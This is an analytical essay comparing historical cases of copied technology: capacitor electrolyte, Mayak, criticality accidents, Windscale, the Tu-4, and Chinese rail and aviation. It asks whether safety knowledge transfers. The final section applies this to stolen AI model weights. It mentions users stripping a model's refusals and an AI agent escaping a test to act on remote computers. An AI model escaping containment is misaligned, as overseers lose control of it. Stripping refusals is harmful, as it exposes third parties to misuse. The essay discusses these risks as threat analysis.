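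The theft story comes from Passive Component Industry Magazine's *Low-ESR Aluminum Electrolytic Failures Linked to Taiwanese Raw Material Problems* (2002). According to its sources, a scientist left the Japanese manufacturer Rubycon for Luminous Town Electric in China and copied Rubycon's electrolyte there. Members of the scientist's staff then left with only part of the formula and sold a cheap electrolyte to capacitor makers in Taiwan. Japanese manufacturers tested the Taiwanese capacitors and found they failed after about 2,000 hours instead of the rated 4,000. Intel said some might last only 250 hours.

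None of the reports says that Luminous's own capacitors burst. If the story is true, a scientist who understood the recipe may have copied it successfully, and the failures began only after other people spread an incomplete version.

*Identification of Missing or Insufficient Electrolyte Constituents in Failed Aluminum Electrolytic Capacitors* (Hillman and Helmold, 2004) describes an investigation of the failures, carried out at the University of Maryland at the request of a capacitor supplier. Hillman and Helmold found hydrogen in the failed parts but no trace of the compounds that normally absorb it. The phosphates that protect aluminium from water were also missing. The electrolyte was slightly alkaline, with a pH between 7 and 8, compared with about 4 in good Japanese capacitors. Alkaline liquids dissolve aluminium, and the electrolyte contained dissolved aluminium.

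The chemistry is therefore fairly clear, but it is unclear whether the formula was stolen. An unnamed source in Taiwan largely confirmed the theft for IEEE Spectrum's *Leaking Capacitors Muck up Motherboards*. Lien Yan, the company accused of buying the formula, denied everything and said almost none of the capacitor makers under suspicion had been its customers. It called the story a smear by Japanese competitors, whose products cost about four times as much as Taiwanese ones. The competitors did have a motive, and the first report came from contacts in Japan.

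The dates also fit the theft story poorly. Arthur (2003), in *Stolen formula for capacitors causing computers to burn out*, puts both the scientist's move to China and the staff's departure in 2001. But a repairer in Utah told IEEE Spectrum that complaints about leaking capacitors began at the end of that year. Within a few months, the defectors would have had to set up a business and sell their electrolyte, and other companies would have had to build it into capacitors, circuit boards and computers that then failed. This Week in Amateur Radio's *The Capacitor Plague of the Early 2000s* dates the first failures to around 1999, which a theft in 2001 can't explain.

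fivenewscrypto's *The early 2000s capacitor plague is probably not just a stolen recipe* (2025) also points to hotter chips, counterfeit parts and complicated supply chains. A manufacturer could have left out the additives without stealing anything, simply by developing its own water-based electrolyte in a hurry. Taiwanese firms often got their formulas from a local research institute, according to IEEE Spectrum. So the missing additives caused failures, but copying may not be why they were missing.

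The mistake was hard to spot, whoever made it. A capacitor without the additives works well when it leaves the factory, and even one that lasts only 250 hours will run continuously for ten days. A buyer would have had to run samples for weeks or months to find the problem. Jackcon, whose trademark was on some of the failed parts, said its capacitors had passed quality tests. The trade publisher Dennis Zogbi suspected that contract manufacturers had been buying from cheap suppliers outside their customers' approved lists.

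### Doses at Mayak

The Soviet Union began making plutonium in 1948 at Mayak, a secret complex in the Urals. Its managers had material from spies in the American project, as well as the Smyth Report, an official history that the US government published in 1945 and the Soviet Union translated. They departed from the design of the American plant at Hanford in some ways, such as by making the fuel channels in their first reactor vertical instead of horizontal.

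Workers at the reactor plant received an average external dose of 936 millisieverts in 1949, according to *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008). The usual limit for radiation workers today is 20 millisieverts a year. In 1950 and 1951, more than 30% of the workers received over 1,000 millisieverts a year. *Beyond Chernobyl* says that about 6,000 workers passed that level between 1946 and 1960 and that more than 2,000 developed some form of radiation sickness.

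Hanford's workers received far less, an average of around 30 millisieverts over a whole career, according to studies of them. The average Mayak reactor worker received that much in about 12 days of 1949. Doses varied a lot between parts of Mayak, and *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* describes annual averages of around 200 milligrays "or higher" until 1953. For this kind of radiation, that is roughly 200 millisieverts a year, still several times the average career dose at Hanford.

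One possible explanation for this is that the Soviets had copied the bomb without its safety knowledge, and papers on the workers' health often offer something close to it. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* cites "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials", and *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques for internal exposures to ionising radiation* cites poor equipment as well as ignorance of what radiation does to the body. The explanation has some merit, since nobody in 1948 had much experience of large workforces receiving high doses for years.

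The managers at Mayak knew enough to protect their workers much better than they did. In 1948 the Soviet authorities set a limit of 0.1 rem a day, or 300 millisieverts a year, about the same as the American wartime limit. In 1949 the reactor workers received three times the Soviet limit on average. The Smyth Report had described shielding, remote handling and badges for measuring each worker's dose. Mayak issued film badges, and its managers kept the plant running even though they knew doses exceeded the limit.

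In January 1949, leaks forced Mayak to shut down its reactor and replace the tubes that held the fuel. Participants later recalled that the managers could have discarded the fuel fairly safely, or had workers pull it out for reuse and take much higher radiation doses. The managers chose to reuse it because the reactor held nearly all the Soviet Union's uranium and Stalin wanted a bomb.

The historian Kate Brown adds that plant leaders saved money on training, worker safety and radiation monitoring, while security officials kept workers ignorant of the dangers of the materials they handled. Some of the ignorance at Mayak was therefore deliberate. Even if a spy had delivered every safety manual at Hanford, security officials would presumably have kept them from the workers.

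Mayak treated the people living downstream no better. Between 1949 and 1956 it released radioactive waste into the Techa, a river which villagers drank from. Standring and colleagues report that the authorities evacuated about 7,500 people, but only after they had received most of their radiation dose. In 1957 a tank of waste exploded and contaminated at least 15,000 square kilometres. Hanford's managers weren't always careful with their neighbours either. In December 1949 they deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment without telling the people who lived nearby.

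### Criticality accidents on both sides

Criticality accidents allow a closer comparison. If too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in one place, a chain reaction can start and expose everyone nearby to a burst of radiation. The container's shape also matters, because neutrons escape more easily from a long thin pipe than from a wide tank.

American and Russian specialists jointly compiled the known accidents in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000). The table's figures for process plants come from that review, and the other figures are counts of its individual entries.

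| Country | Accidents in process plants | Deaths in those accidents | Accidents in experiments and research reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other countries | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Soviet Union, which copied the technology, had nearly twice as many accidents in its plants as the United States, which originated it. With experiments included, the United States had more accidents, 33 compared with 19 Soviet or Russian ones. The originator may have had to do more of the dangerous experiments, or the Americans may simply have done more of everything. These counts can't be converted to rates because nobody has published how much material each country handled. Both countries had about one process accident a year around 1960, when they were rapidly increasing production.

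Seven of the 13 accidents were at Mayak. In the first, in March 1953, two operators moved plutonium solution into a vessel that the log wrongly listed as empty. The plant limited each vessel to 500 grams and had banned the use of certain vessels, but staff were ignoring both rules. The operators had no training in criticality. When the liquid foamed and grew hot, they moved it again, told nobody and finished their shift. One of them later lost both legs. Someone at Mayak understood the danger well enough to write sensible rules, but the plant had not gotten its staff to learn and follow them.

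Missing knowledge played a larger part in the 1957 and 1958 accidents. The plant had been estimating safe dimensions by calculation, because it had no directly applicable measurements for its uranium solutions. After an accident killed an operator in April 1957, Mayak set up a small laboratory to make the measurements. The following January, its team finished an experiment and grew impatient with the required procedure, which was to drain the vessel into small bottles. Three of them lifted it to pour out the rest. Tilting the vessel changed the shape of the liquid, their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, and all three died within a week. McLaughlin and colleagues list both the skipped procedure and a poor grasp of how much the shape mattered as factors.

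Production targets also made the plants more dangerous. Before the 1953 accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes because these allowed higher output. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. Soviet engineers had known about the hazard for 15 years when, that December, a Mayak supervisor ordered an improvised transfer of plutonium solution to bring a tank back within its limit. After the first burst of radiation, the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving and went back into the room, where another burst followed. The accident killed one person.

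Japan's only accident of this kind happened even though the country was an American ally with decades of published guidance available. In 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura departed from the authorized procedure and put far too much uranium solution into one tank, and two of them died.

### Windscale and the energy stored in graphite

British scientists had worked on the American bomb project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of nuclear information. Britain then built two plutonium reactors at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland, which started up in 1950 and 1951. They had graphite cores like the American reactors at Hanford but used air for cooling instead of water.

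Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy. If the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms fall back into place and release the energy as heat, which can trigger further releases. British scientists knew about some effects of radiation on graphite, but they understood the danger of stored energy only after they had settled the design. The American physicist Edward Teller raised it during a visit in 1948. After the reactors heated up unexpectedly in 1952, the operators began warming the cores periodically to release the energy.

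In October 1957, operators at Windscale's first reactor in Britain were heating its graphite core for the ninth time to release energy that had built up in it. The temperatures seemed to be falling too soon, so they heated the core again. The instruments were placed for normal running and probably missed the hottest spots. Fuel caught fire and burned for days, and the authorities poured away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later estimates attributed roughly 200 cancers to the accident.

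William Penney, the leader of Britain's bomb project, headed the inquiry, which blamed the second heating. It also found that the operators had no proper manual for releasing the stored energy. The plant had been doing this for years by 1957, but the British had not written down what they had learned for the operators.

Windscale was also under pressure to produce material for a British hydrogen bomb. To raise output, the managers had modified the fuel and loaded the reactor with cartridges that may have been easier to ignite. Britain wanted the bomb partly to persuade the Americans to share nuclear information again, which they did in 1958. So the American cutoff probably contributed to the fire both by leaving the designers short of information and by giving the government a reason to hurry.

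One piece of American safety experience did reach Britain. The physicist John Cockcroft heard in the United States that radioactive particles had been found around a reactor site at Oak Ridge, and he insisted on filters at the top of Windscale's chimneys. Adding them so late was expensive, and colleagues called them Cockcroft's Folly. The Oak Ridge particles turned out not to have come from the reactor, but the filters caught much of the radioactive material released in the 1957 Windscale fire.

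### An exact copy of a bomber

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers that were damaged or short of fuel landed in the Soviet Far East, and Stalin kept them. He ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft exactly. Tupolev's teams took one apart, measured and drew its parts, and flew the first Tu-4 in May 1947. The Soviet Union built more than 800 of them.

Stalin's order to make an exact copy of the B-29 largely stopped the engineers from leaving out parts they didn't understand, so the Tu-4 had features such as pressurized cabins whether or not anyone knew every reason for their design. Exact copying seems to reproduce the safety features built into the original.

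Copying a design can also copy its dangers. The B-29's engines tended to catch fire, and in February 1943 a burning prototype crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing everyone aboard and about twenty people on the ground. The Soviets didn't copy this engine when they built the Tu-4, their version of the B-29, but only because they already had a suitable one. Since one of the Tu-4's most safety-critical parts wasn't a copy, even this famous case is a less pure test than it looks.

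A captured aircraft also does not come with all the knowledge needed to keep it flying. Mechanics have to learn which parts wear out first, and crews have to practise for engine failures. The Soviet air force had to develop much of this knowledge and training without Boeing. The Soviet copy included the safety features, but there seems to be no reliable public accident rate for the Tu-4 to compare with the B-29's, so it is unclear how many lives those features saved.

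### Licensed trains and purchased airliners

In the 2000s, China openly licensed the designs for its first modern high-speed trains from Japanese and European manufacturers and Canada's Bombardier. On July 23, 2011, one train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou. Four carriages fell from a viaduct, and 40 people died.

Foreign engineers had warned that China was running its railway too fast and might not understand everything it had bought. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Japanese supplier had sold a Chinese company signalling components but concealed their inner workings. A senior executive at the supplier wondered how anyone could build them safely into a larger system. How the components worked seems to be the kind of safety knowledge that isn't transferred with the technology.

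The official investigation, which reported that December, found a different cause. Lightning had blown a fuse in a station's signalling unit, which a Chinese institute had designed. Since the nineteenth century, railways have followed the principle that a broken signal should show red. This unit instead kept sending the information it had before the failure, so the line looked clear while a stopped train was on it. The investigators blamed the unit's faulty design, the railway ministry's careless approval of it and staff who responded badly once equipment began to fail. They held 54 officials responsible.

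The Chinese government was investigating itself, and it had an interest in blaming a minister it had already removed for corruption. But blaming foreign secrecy would have been more convenient for it than finding that Chinese engineers had broken a basic engineering rule. If the findings are right, haste and weak oversight caused the crash, and the copied trains had little to do with it.

The railway then cut its speeds and checked its equipment. By the mid-2020s the network had grown to more than 45,000 kilometres, several times its size in 2011, without another collision like Wenzhou. A derailment after a landslide killed a driver in 2022, but the overall record is good for a system that many people had considered unsafe.

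China's airlines improved even more. In June 1994 an airliner broke up near Xi'an, killing all 160 people aboard, because mechanics had swapped two connectors in the autopilot. It was one of several deadly crashes in those years. But Chinese airlines had no fatal airliner accidents from August 2010 until March 2022, when a crash killed 132 people. China's nuclear power stations, many of them based on French, American or Russian designs, have had no accident comparable to Chernobyl or Fukushima.

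In an interview with AI2050, a programme that funds AI research, Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied nuclear locks, said that China often leads the world on safety measures in aviation and nuclear power. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was trying to improve aviation safety in India, it held China up as a model. This is puzzling because many people expect technology to be less safe in an authoritarian country where it may outpace regulation.

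Ding gives some of the credit to international industry associations. A crash anywhere hurts every airline's reputation, so airlines have a reason to help the weakest among them. Companies share incident reports in private, where their peers can press them to improve. These associations reveal little to outsiders, so the explanation is hard to check.

Chinese airlines also had to change how people reported mistakes. American airlines encourage reports by protecting the people who make them, but Chinese staff feared punishment. According to Ding, China responded by punishing people more for staying silent. It got similar reporting without copying the American practice, which weighs against the claim that safety culture can't be transferred.

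These cases suggest that recipients can supply safety of their own. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that covert copying leaves safety behind, because these recipients bought their machines and got manuals, training and someone to call for help. Boeing wants its Chinese customers to fly safely, but a developer whose model has been copied through fake accounts has no such relationship with the copier and may not know which model to worry about.

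### The cases that people remember

The capacitor story is popular because the defectors stole a formula, copied it incompletely, and the capacitors made with it exploded. If they had copied the whole formula, hardly anyone outside the industry would have heard of them.

This makes collections of historical cases a poor guide to how often copying goes wrong. Suppose companies copy 1,000 technologies, 10% of the copies fail badly, and people remember 80% of the failures but only 2% of the successes. They will remember 80 failures and 18 successes, and conclude that about four in five copies fail badly. Even the true rate of 10% wouldn't show that copying is dangerous unless the originals failed less often.

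Successful copies are easy to find, though they get little attention. In the 1940s, Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines, which Soviet engineers then copied without a licence. The copies powered the MiG-15, a successful fighter, but the case rarely comes up in arguments about stolen technology.

Another problem is that people look for a theft after something has failed. When a capacitor bursts, someone asks where the recipe came from, and competitors readily suggest an answer. Nobody asks this about capacitors that work, so some of the link between theft and failure may reflect which cases were investigated.

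A better method is to choose a technology in advance and record what happened to everyone who used it. The criticality review comes closest to this, but it has gaps. France and China both produced plutonium for weapons, yet neither appears among the review's 22 process-plant accidents. This may be because they were careful or because they didn't disclose their accidents. Earlier editions also lacked the Soviet Union's accidents, which would have made the copier look much safer than the originator.

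These six cases show which explanations are possible. A missing ingredient can ruin a product, as the capacitors' chemistry shows. A recipient can also have the relevant knowledge and ignore it, as at Mayak, or start badly and become very safe, as China's airlines did. The cases don't show which of these is most common, and they were chosen partly because they point in different directions.

### How weights differ from machines

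Tupolev's engineers had to rebuild each part of a B-29 in a Soviet factory, but stolen weights can be used without rebuilding anything. Nobody can leave out part of the model by accident, as happened with the capacitor additives, so the capacitor case is a poor analogy for stolen weights. It fits distillation better, since a student model can do well on initial tests while lacking something its teacher had.

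The bigger difference is that a stolen model's safety features are more likely to be removed afterwards. Safety features in machines mostly protect the user or keep the machine working. An air force that steals a bomber wants the cabin to stay pressurized and has no reason to remove the fire extinguishers. A model's refusals protect other people from the user, so some users will go to the trouble of removing them.

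For the same reason, the market corrects the two kinds of failure differently. Lien Yan lost 30% of its orders once customers suspected its electrolyte was faulty, and passengers on China's airlines could see the crashes, but the victims of a misused model are seldom its developer's customers.

Mayak may be the closest match for the dangers inside an AI company. Its workers needed training, alarms and managers who would stop production. A perfect copy of the American reactor would have supplied none of these, and neither would a perfect copy of Claude. But the physical process at Mayak stopped when the liquid boiled away or somebody drained the tank, and the harm stayed mostly within the building. An AI agent that escapes from a test can act on computers in other countries within minutes.

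Stolen or published AI weights are also harder to repair than these older technologies. Soviet plants replaced their dangerous vessels, China's railway slowed its trains, and the circuit-board maker ABIT offered to fix or replace boards that customers sent back. Nobody can recall weights this way. A developer can offer a safer version, but the people it most needs to reach will keep the old copy.
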